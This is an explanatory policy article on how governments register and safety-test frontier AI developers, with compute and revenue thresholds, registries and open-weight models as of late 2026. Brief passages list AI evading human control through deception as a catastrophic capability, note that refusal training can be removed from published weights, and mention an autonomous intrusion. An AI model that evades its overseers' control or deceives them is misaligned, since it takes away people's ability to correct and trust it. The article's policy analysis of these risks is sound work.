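# Registering and safety-testing the most capable AI systems, and whether open-weight developers should be covered

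## What the proposal is and which rules already exist

Frontier AI regulation is a set of proposals for government oversight of the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which the policy literature calls frontier models. In the usual version, a developer registers with a regulator and tests each model for severe dangers. Stricter versions also require approval before release. Parts of these proposals are already law in the European Union and California, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The United States has no federal statute on the subject, though Congress was considering three competing texts in early December 2026.

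The main dispute is over developers who publish their models for anyone to download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and switch it off, but loses both abilities over copies that others download and run themselves. Some people argue that publishing a model therefore calls for stricter rules. Others respond that rules designed for models run on a company's servers would end publication, along with the research and competition that depend on it.

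### How developers train and release a model

A frontier model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them. Training starts with random weights. The program takes in a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words), and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software scores the error, normally as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. It then calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a small step in that direction. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) remarked in *Frontier AI Regulation* on the broad range of abilities that emerge from such a simple exercise. Developers don't write these abilities in by hand,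 so they have to test for them afterwards.

A second stage, post-training, adjusts the same weights using a smaller, more selective dataset, such as example conversations and problems with checkable answers. The developer uses this stage to train the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Because the refusal behavior is stored in the weights, anyone who has the weights can try to train this behavior away.

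Engineers estimate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, as roughly six times the number of weights in use multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model that uses one trillion weights and trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^26 operations, which is the threshold for a frontier model in the American state laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns an input into an output.

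With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and sells access. The model runs on the developer's servers, which receive the customer's text and send back only the answer. The developer can therefore log requests, block some of them, close an abuser's account, fix a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer posts the weights on a public site. Anyone with suitable hardware, owned or rented, can run a copy, and the developer can't see what passes through it. If the developer takes down the original page, people who already have copies can still use, retrain and share them.

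Developers have real but incomplete control over their closed models. Anderljung and colleagues considered it difficult to prevent misuse of any widely used model, however the developer releases it. Someone who steals a closed model's weights also gains roughly the same access as someone who lawfully downloads an open-weight model.

Many people loosely call downloadable models "open-source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard for open software licences, adopted a stricter definition for AI in October 2024. An open-source system must also come with the code for training and running it, enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and terms that let anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. Meta's Llama 3 models have public weights but don't meet this definition, because their licence requires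 companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. Anderljung and colleagues used "open-source" for any free release, even one with a restrictive licence, so the term can have either meaning in the older literature. The difference also matters in law, because some exemptions in the EU AI Act depend on the licence as well as on public weights.

### The harms at issue

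The proposal covers rare but severe events and leaves most complaints about AI, such as bias or lost jobs, to other laws. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of sufficiently dangerous capabilities: enabling a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive personalised disinformation, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

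The American definition no longer includes disinformation. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The bill excludes information that people can find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model.

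These harms were still forecasts in 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues wrote that existing models did not yet appear to have such severe capabilities and based their case on what the next generation could do. By 2026 lawmakers could point to actual incidents. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, links the latest push in Washington to a run of cybersecurity incidents, above all the breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. Plaintiffs have sued OpenAI over that breach and argue that it is no defence that the intrusion was autonomous.

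### Where the proposal came from

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee that the country should create an agency to license AI efforts above a certain scale of capability. The agency could revoke the licence of a developer that broke its safety standards. Altman also asked for tests of dangerous capabilities and for independent audits.

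*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July. Its 24 authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes, and not all of them endorsed every claim in it. Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for singling out frontier models. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, safeguards on a widely used model are hard to make reliable, and models can spread quickly to people who will remove the safeguards. The third reason is the most relevant to open weights.

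The paper then argued for three "building blocks": a process for setting the safety standards developers must meet, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are building, and a mechanism to secure compliance. It was less definite about the third than Altman had been. It treated licensing as one option, alongside a supervisory authority with power to punish violations, and warned that regulating too much or moving too slowly could do harm. It also conceded that its definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a statute.

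### From publishing information to needing a licence

The rules that governments have written since then differ mostly in how much power they give to officials. The lightest duty is to publish information. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a June 2026 legal comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, the California, New York and Illinois laws all require large developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and decides on deployment. Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new model and report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two. A developer can satisfy these laws with a thin framework as long as it covers the required topics, publishes honestly and does what the framework says.

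Registration requires a developer to file information with a regulator and keep it current, so that officials know who is building frontier models and whom to ask about them. The regulator cannot refuse the filing on safety grounds, so registration by itself keeps no model off the market. The New York and Illinois laws, which take effect in January 2027, will require large developers to file details of their ownership and business. The FRONTIER Act would create a federal equivalent, with a public registry.

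A duty to evaluate goes further, because the developer has to find out something new about its model. A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model has a dangerous capability and whether its safeguards hold. Who runs the test and what follows from a bad result vary widely. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a large developer sets its own risk thresholds, assesses each model against them and then decides whether to deploy. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from December, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

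An outside audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework. Independent verification also judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, so a company with a weak framework could pass an audit and fail verification. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the July bill would require an annual audit of large developers. The very largest would also need verification by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department, though the model itself would not need a licence. To pass verification, a model's expected benefits would have to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves the verifier a lot of room for judgement.

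Under the strictest approaches, the government can stop a model. It can do so through an emergency power or through licensing, which differ in what happens when officials do nothing. Under the emergency power in the July bill, a model stays in use unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary has to justify the order at a hearing, and a provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90. Under licensing, the model stays off the market until the developer makes the case for it and the regulator approves it. Hashim and colleagues classify the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill from Adam Schiff, as licensing. Timing matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because an order issued after release can shut down a closed model's server but cannot retrieve copies of published weights.

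### The rules in December 2026

The European Union legislated first, with an AI Act that entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers whose models pose what the Act calls "systemic risk" must notify the European Commission, evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine them began on 2 August 2026.

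The three American state laws closely resemble one another. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 and has opened registration before the law takes effect, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

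Federal policy has so far relied on voluntary cooperation. The executive order of 2 June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", set up a voluntary framework in which certain developers share models with the government before public release, so that officials can assess the risks to national security and cybersecurity. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, dates the order to 1 June. The arrangement may not be fully voluntary in practice, since Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

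In late September six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed another White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, though Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

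The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would put much of this into statute, but the bill does not appear to have advanced since July. LegiScan's bill tracker, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed its introduction and referral to two House committees on 23 July, and nothing later as of early September. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, was pressing for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill. There is no record that the markup took place.

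Lori Trahan, the Democrat who led the bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte, has released a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally sponsored. The July version would have barred states from imposing new requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, as would its two rival bills, according to Hashim and colleagues. Any of these bills still unfinished when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

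| Rule | What it is | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | EU regulation with duties for general-purpose models, and more for those posing systemic risk | Entered into force 1 August 2024 | Model duties apply; Commission can fine since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | State law on published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers | Signed September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
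| New York RAISE Act | State law with similar publication and reporting duties, plus registration | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; registration open |
| Illinois SB 315 | State law with similar duties, plus annual independent audits | Signed July 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits start in 2028 |
| US executive order | Framework for sharing models with the federal government before release | 2 June 2026 | In effect; formally voluntary |
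| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Federal bill on publication, registration, audit, verification and emergency orders | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Not enacted; no recorded action since referral to committee; revised version out |

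## Deciding which developers and models are covered

A rule for frontier models needs a test to identify them, ideally one that a developer can apply before paying for training. Most lawmakers have based the test on training compute, often combined with the size of the company. The White House order of June 2026 relies on measured capability, and one academic proposal would regulate the company as a whole. The choice of test affects open-weight developers even when open weights aren't one of the criteria, because a company can spend heavily on a model, give it away and earn very little.

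### Training compute

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives the same figure in the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The American state laws and the July text of the FRONTIER Act set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

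Written as a formula, the usual estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the weights a model uses to process a given token. Each requires about two operations per token (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software works out the correction, which gives the 6 in the formula. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the total number of parameters in the formula, but only for dense models, which use every weight on every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights on each token, so using the total for them gives far too high a figure. For a model with one trillion weights, 40 billion of them active, trained on 30 trillion tokens, the total gives 1.8 × 10^26 operations,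 while the active parameters give a better estimate of 7.2 × 10^24.

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | EU line (10^25) | US line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 30 trillion | 7.2 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| 400 billion | 30 trillion | 7.2 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| 600 billion | 40 trillion | 1.44 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

The 40-billion-parameter model is below both thresholds, though it would still count as a general-purpose model in the EU. The Commission's guideline for that category is 10^23 operations for models that generate language, images or video. The 400-billion-parameter model triggers the EU's systemic-risk duties but does not make its developer a frontier developer in the United States. The 600-billion-parameter model exceeds every threshold.

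The Commission also accepts an estimate of compute based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the developer achieves. If Nvidia H100 chips ran at half their peak speed, as the Commission assumes in its example, training the largest model would take 50,000 of them about 67 days. An outsider who knows roughly what hardware a company used can therefore roughly check its claims.

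Compute is attractive mainly because it is practical. A developer knows roughly how much it will use when it reserves the chips, and nobody has to agree beforehand on which capabilities are dangerous. The European Commission considers compute reasonably straightforward to estimate but calls it an "imperfect proxy" for capability. It allows a 30 per cent margin of error, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith might have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

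Neither threshold marks a point at which models become dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that no finding in the machine-learning literature ties 10^26 operations to catastrophic risk. That number appeared in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and most supporters defended the figure as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4.

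### Company size

A compute threshold alone would put the same duties on a start-up as on Google, so the state laws add a second tier based on revenue. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and a frontier developer with annual gross revenue above $500 million is a large frontier developer. California and New York both count revenue from the preceding calendar year and include affiliates (companies under common control). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the statutory text for California, and IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, gives the New York definitions.

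California places more duties on large frontier developers than on smaller ones. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and publish a report with each new model. A smaller developer's report can be little more than a product description, with the release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Only large developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

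Legislators changed these coverage rules substantially during drafting. California's revenue threshold was $100 million until the bill's sponsors raised it to address opposition, according to a committee analysis, the California Assembly's *SB 53*. New York's first version applied to models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final New York law follows California's tiers but, unlike California's law, exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research.

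Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a large frontier developer is a company that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large frontier developer had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Revenue and spending are both measured over the preceding 36 months, a window that moves forward on the first day of each month. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, argued in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, that tying coverage to heavy AI investment would reach a handful of companies and spare start-ups.

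A frontier developer below both tiers would still have to produce transparency reports and incident reports, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison notes that an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, set a minimum revenue even for this basic category. The July bill has no such minimum.

Two hypothetical laboratories show how these tests work. Each has trained the 600-billion-parameter model from the table above and published its weights, and neither has affiliates. Over the past 36 months, each has spent $1.5 billion on AI development, while Laboratory A had revenue of $30 million and Laboratory B had $200 million.

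| Test | Period | Laboratory A ($30 million) | Laboratory B ($200 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York, large: revenue above $500 million | Preceding calendar year | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, large: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Preceding 36 months | No | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, very large: revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Preceding 36 months | No | No |

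Neither laboratory is large under the state laws, since a company that earned $200 million in three years cannot have earned $500 million in one of them. Under the July bill, Laboratory B would have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor and register. Laboratory A would have to do none of this, even though it built the same model at the same cost. A laboratory's tier also depends on the period over which revenue is counted. If Laboratory A earned $30 million every year, its 36-month total would be $90 million and it would also be in the large tier. The EU's systemic-risk test has no revenue condition, so the model would exceed the EU threshold whichever laboratory built it.

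These size tests can exempt an open-weight developer from the heavier duties, even though none of them refers to open weights. Once a laboratory publishes its weights, other companies can sell access to the model and users can run it themselves, so the laboratory may earn much less than a closed competitor with the same budget. Meta would not be exempt, because its revenue is far above $500 million, and the affiliate rule would cover a small laboratory that belongs to a large company. A closed laboratory that is funded by investors and sells nothing would be exempt for the same reason as Laboratory A. A company's revenue shows fairly well whether it can afford an auditor, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous its model is.

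### Measured capability

Officials could instead test what a model can do, regardless of how its developer built it. The June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), takes this approach, but only for cyber capabilities. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which runs US signals intelligence, decides which models meet it after consulting other officials.

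A capability test is the most closely tied to the harms the laws are meant to prevent. It would cover a small model that hacks well but not a huge one that doesn't, and a developer could not escape it by training more cheaply. The order's version has a gap, since it would not cover a model that gives dangerous help with biology but is mediocre at hacking.

Capability criteria are harder to plan around, however, because a developer can estimate compute before training starts but can measure capability only once the model exists. The law firm Ropes & Gray also points out that because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether their models meet them, and the public gets no chance to comment on them. It adds that foreign developers may hesitate to give their models to an American intelligence agency. That could hinder any attempt to bring in the Chinese companies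 behind many of the best open-weight models.

A deeper objection, from Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that a law covering only models with dangerous capabilities gives companies a reason not to look for them, and at present the public learns about these capabilities largely from the companies' own tests. Researchers also disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Regulation is partly meant to settle such questions, so Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unwise to make the law's coverage depend on the answers. The objection is strongest when developers test their own models and weaker when a government agency tests them, provided the agency can require access. The June order does not give an agency that power.

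The EU supplements its compute threshold with an assessment of capability. Under Article 51, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Most developers can still rely on their training compute, which they can calculate, to tell whether they are covered.

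### Regulating the company

Ball was a policy researcher who had joined the White House science office by the time the paper appeared, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They propose a law that mainly regulates companies and determines which ones are covered by how much they spend. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Revenue doesn't matter, so either both of the invented laboratories would be covered or neither would. Neither would be covered if each spread its spending evenly at $500 million a year, but both would be if $1.1 billion of that spending fell in the previous calendar year.

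They mainly argue that many of the risks do not come from any single model. A company might guard a training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might run dozens of small models together, none of which would cross a compute threshold alone. It might also create a danger by connecting a capable agent that lacks information on making biological weapons to a weaker model that has it.

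A company-based law also avoids having to define when an old model becomes a new one. A law that requires disclosures for each "new model" needs that definition, because developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have companies report at regular intervals on new capabilities in anything they are training, storing or deploying, and report major decisions in between. They also expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the models, so officials would need to revise the threshold less often.

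Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. They contrast this with medicines, which the manufacturer's actions do not usually make more dangerous after shipping. The bank comparison fits closed models better than published weights, which are more like medicines because the developer cannot recall them. The argument still applies to what an open-weight developer does before release, including how it secures and tests the model.

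Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. The affiliate rules in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act are meant to prevent this. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already deal with such schemes in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that evasion would be conspicuous in an industry with so few leading firms. They admit that they have no very good answer to the possibility that much smaller companies will one day build models capable of helping with biological weapons. California's legislators had the same worry, and SB 53 includes a finding that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

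American texts already mix the two approaches. A developer comes under the law by having a model above 10^26 operations, but the safety framework that large developers must write also addresses the company's governance and security. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such a hybrid a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps the weaknesses of the compute test because it uses that test to decide who is covered.

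### Why compute thresholds go out of date

A fixed computing threshold can miss dangerous models and also catch harmless ones. As training methods improve, developers need less computing to reach the same capability. If a developer could match the 600-billion-parameter model with a third of the operations, the new model would take 4.8 × 10^25 operations, and its developer would no longer be a frontier developer under the American texts, although the model could do everything its predecessor could. Cheaper chips have the opposite effect, because more companies can afford to train models that exceed the threshold but are nowhere near the frontier. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold in the coming months.

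When a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, called the parent, the process is known as distillation. The Commission's guidelines count the computing used to generate private training data, but not the computing used to train the parent. Suppose the 600-billion-parameter model writes one trillion of the 30 trillion tokens used to train the 40-billion-parameter one. Generating text takes about two operations per active weight per token, so those tokens require about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Adding the 7.2 × 10^24 used to train the smaller model gives 8.4 × 10^24, which is under the EU line because the parent's 1.44 × 10^26 training operations are excluded.

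The same guidelines count the compute used to generate outputs that the developer discards. If the developer had to generate ten tokens for every one it kept, generation alone would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations and push the smaller model over the threshold. Text that is already public adds nothing to the total, even if another model wrote it. The definitions in California and New York count the original training run and later modifications, and do not mention synthetic data. New York's original bill covered distilled models, but MultiState notes that the final law does not.

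Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, often comes after the main training run. The American definitions count this computing, so a model that uses 9 × 10^25 operations in its main run and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning exceeds the 10^26 threshold. When a different company does the later training, separate tests for modifiers apply. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the EU's main test sets the threshold at a third of the original model's compute. Even when reinforcement learning is counted, a compute threshold can miss capable models, because reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability for relatively little computing. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan cited industry estimates that all training after the main run used 10 to 20 per cent of total compute, and many observers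 expected that share to rise.

No threshold includes the computing that a model uses when it runs. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering and does better on many tasks when it has more time. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Other leading developers soon adopted the method. The problem is greater with open weights, because whoever downloads the model decides how much computing to give it, and a well-funded user may get better results than the developer saw in testing.

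These gaps also give companies a reason to plan ways to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers could settle open accounting questions in their own favour, such as whether a failed and restarted run counts twice, and that regulators would then have to audit training records with little gain in safety. Clear counting rules like the Commission's make this harder but need frequent revision.

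### Who may change a threshold

The European Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but it has been slow to use this power. It can also shift the threshold in practice by revising its guidelines on which operations count. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that the Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026, but by April it had not committed to a change.

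California's legislature decides which developers the state's law covers. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change this by regulation, but legislators removed that power. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether outsiders can verify this, and what the open-source community thinks. A compute threshold makes it easy for developers to tell in advance whether they are covered, while outsiders can easily verify revenue, at least for companies that publish accounts.

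Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the regulator could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. An Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years and decide whether to raise them. Any increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Allowing only increases would protect small developers from an agency that might want to widen its reach, while letting the thresholds keep up with inflation and cheaper hardware.

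The restriction makes it harder for the Under Secretary to follow the bill's own instructions, which are to set thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. More efficient training lets developers build dangerous models with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the Under Secretary could not lower it. Nor could the Under Secretary lower the revenue threshold to cover Laboratory A. The bill also has no equivalent of the EU's power to designate a single model based on its capabilities. If tests found that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could help someone make a biological weapon, even the bill's emergency orders would not apply to it until Congress changed the law.

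## Registration: what is filed, when, and what it lets a regulator do

New York's register is already open. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the online portal on 10 November in the press release *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (SUNY, 2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new unit of the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the register. The department otherwise supervises banks and insurers.

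### Registering the company or the model

Section 4(k) of the FRONTIER Act, in its July text, would require large frontier developers to register. They could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Under Secretary of Commerce. The statement would list every name the company does business under, its main address and US offices, three points of contact and its significant owners. Much of the wording matches New York's filing duty in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026).

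The two texts have the same ownership rules. A private company must name everyone who beneficially owns 5 per cent or more of it, or did in the past five years. A beneficial owner is anyone who enjoys the benefits of ownership, even if the shares are in another name. A publicly traded company must name only owners of 50 per cent or more, and most such companies have none. A laboratory would therefore disclose much less after listing on a stock exchange. A founder who controls a listed company through special voting shares might not be named, unless the regulator counts voting control as an ownership interest.

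Developers don't have to mention a model on either form. A company training five frontier models files the same statement as a company training one, and officials learn about the models through developers' other duties. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm DWT, describes these duties in New York, which closely follow California's. The main duty is to publish a transparency report with each new model. Large developers also send the state confidential summaries about internal use, normally every three months.

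DWT's list of these documents' required contents does not include the model's training compute, its number of parameters, or whether anyone can download its weights. A New York official who wanted a list of open-weight frontier models would have to compile it from company websites. The FRONTIER Act goes slightly further, because it gives the release of a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification". A developer that had sold access to a closed model and then published its weights would owe a new transparency report by the day of publication.

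The European Union registers models. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a developer must notify the Commission when a model meets the test for systemic risk and supply the information that shows this. In the same notice, the developer can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite meeting the test. The Commission must publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

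China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. The measures exclude organisations that develop a model but do not offer it to the Chinese public. A company that builds a public chatbot on someone else's open-weight model may have to make its own filing.

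| | FRONTIER Act, section 4(k) | New York | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the filing | Company | Company | Model | Public service |
| Main contents | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | The same, plus anything else the office requires | Evidence that the model meets the test | Provider, algorithm, self-assessment, security assessment |
| Timing | One year after enactment, or 90 days after the company first becomes large, whichever is later | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model | Within two weeks of meeting the test, or of knowing that the model will meet it | Ten working days after launch on paper; before launch in practice |
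| Renewal | Every year, and on a change of facts or transfer of a model | Every two years, and on the same events | New notice for each model | When the filed details change |
| Public list | Companies | Companies | Models | Services |
| Fee | Share of the cost of the register | Share of the cost of administering the whole law | None in the text | None in the text |
| Penalty for not filing | $10,000 a day | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid fees | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Correction order, then suspension of updates and a fine |

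### The case for a model registry

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, make the fullest case for registering models. They propose that each national government keep a central database of frontier models, which developers would have to enter before public deployment. An entry would cover:

- the developing organisation, and whether the model is open-source
- the model's size in parameters, and a high-level description of its architecture
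- the computing used in training, retraining and post-training, and the hardware
- the amount, type and origin of the training data
- the security protecting the model's key components
- the methods and results of the developer's own evaluations
- what the model does, and how the developer monitors it after deployment

New York's form covers only the first half of the first item. McKernon and colleagues argue that developers already have most of the remaining information, so reporting it should add little work. They would also let developers group models into families and keep entries current only for the most capable ones, with a check twice a year.

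They expect governments to use the database to follow what the leading models can do, identify which models a rule applies to, design new rules and build up their own technical staff. The second use has the clearest precedent. When a company incorporates, it names an agent who can accept, on its behalf, the legal papers that start a court case. The contacts in the New York and federal filings receive official inquiries, but neither text makes them agents for lawsuits. Adding that role would take one sentence and matter most for a foreign developer with no American office.

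The paper argues largely by comparison with other industries. Food facilities that supply the United States give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) their names, addresses, contacts and food categories, which is close to what New York requires of AI companies. The EU's REACH regulation goes much further, requiring anyone who makes or imports more than one tonne of a chemical a year to register it with details of its uses and toxicity. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's registry of products containing nuclear material covers their design, radiation safety and limits on use. Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins register under the Federal Select Agent program, which records what they hold, who has access and how they secure it.

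These examples show that governments routinely collect technical detail about dangerous products, but they give weaker support to the design that McKernon and colleagues recommend, which has no licensing or mandatory safety standards. The FDA's registries support its approval of drugs before sale, and REACH requires special authorisation for the most worrying chemicals. Inspectors check what select-agent laboratories file, and officials run background checks on key staff. An AI registry without inspectors would depend on developers' honesty about figures that outsiders can't easily check, such as the amount of training data, though hardware and training compute are easier to check against each other.

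### Filing before training, after training or before release

Before training, a developer can report how much computing it plans to use, the hardware and the expected finish date, but not what the model will be able to do. After training, it can add test results. A filing made after release is least useful for models with published weights, because people have already downloaded them by the time officials see the filing.

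The EU's two-week period can start before training ends, because it runs from when the developer knows that its model will meet the test. Recital 112, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, justifies this on the grounds that developers plan their computing in advance. It adds that early notice is especially important for models planned for open-source release, because compliance may be harder to secure after release.

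The FRONTIER Act allows a longer delay. Suppose a company that already meets the bill's revenue and spending tests begins its first frontier training run on 1 March, some years after enactment. Using the 50,000 chips from the earlier example, it would finish the main run after about 67 days, on 7 May. Its 90 days to register would run until 30 May. If the model needed little further training, the company could publish the weights before its first registration was due, though it would still have to publish a transparency report by the time of release. New York's law has no such grace period, and a company large enough to be covered has to file before it develops the model.

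The rules could require two short filings. The developer would submit the first when it commits chips to the training run, stating the planned compute and whether it intends to publish the weights. It would submit the second a fixed number of days before release, adding evaluation results. Officials could use that time to read the filing and ask questions, but the developer could release the model when the period ended, even if the answers didn't satisfy them.

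### Public and confidential information

New York and the FRONTIER Act both require a public list of the companies that have filed, so customers, journalists and competitors can see who is missing. Both exclude contact details from publication, but neither specifies whether the owners' names must appear. The FRONTIER Act exempts independent verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests, but not ownership filings. Officials might still withhold parts of those filings under the general protection for confidential business information. A drafter should state in the text whether ownership information is public, since investors will want to know before they invest.

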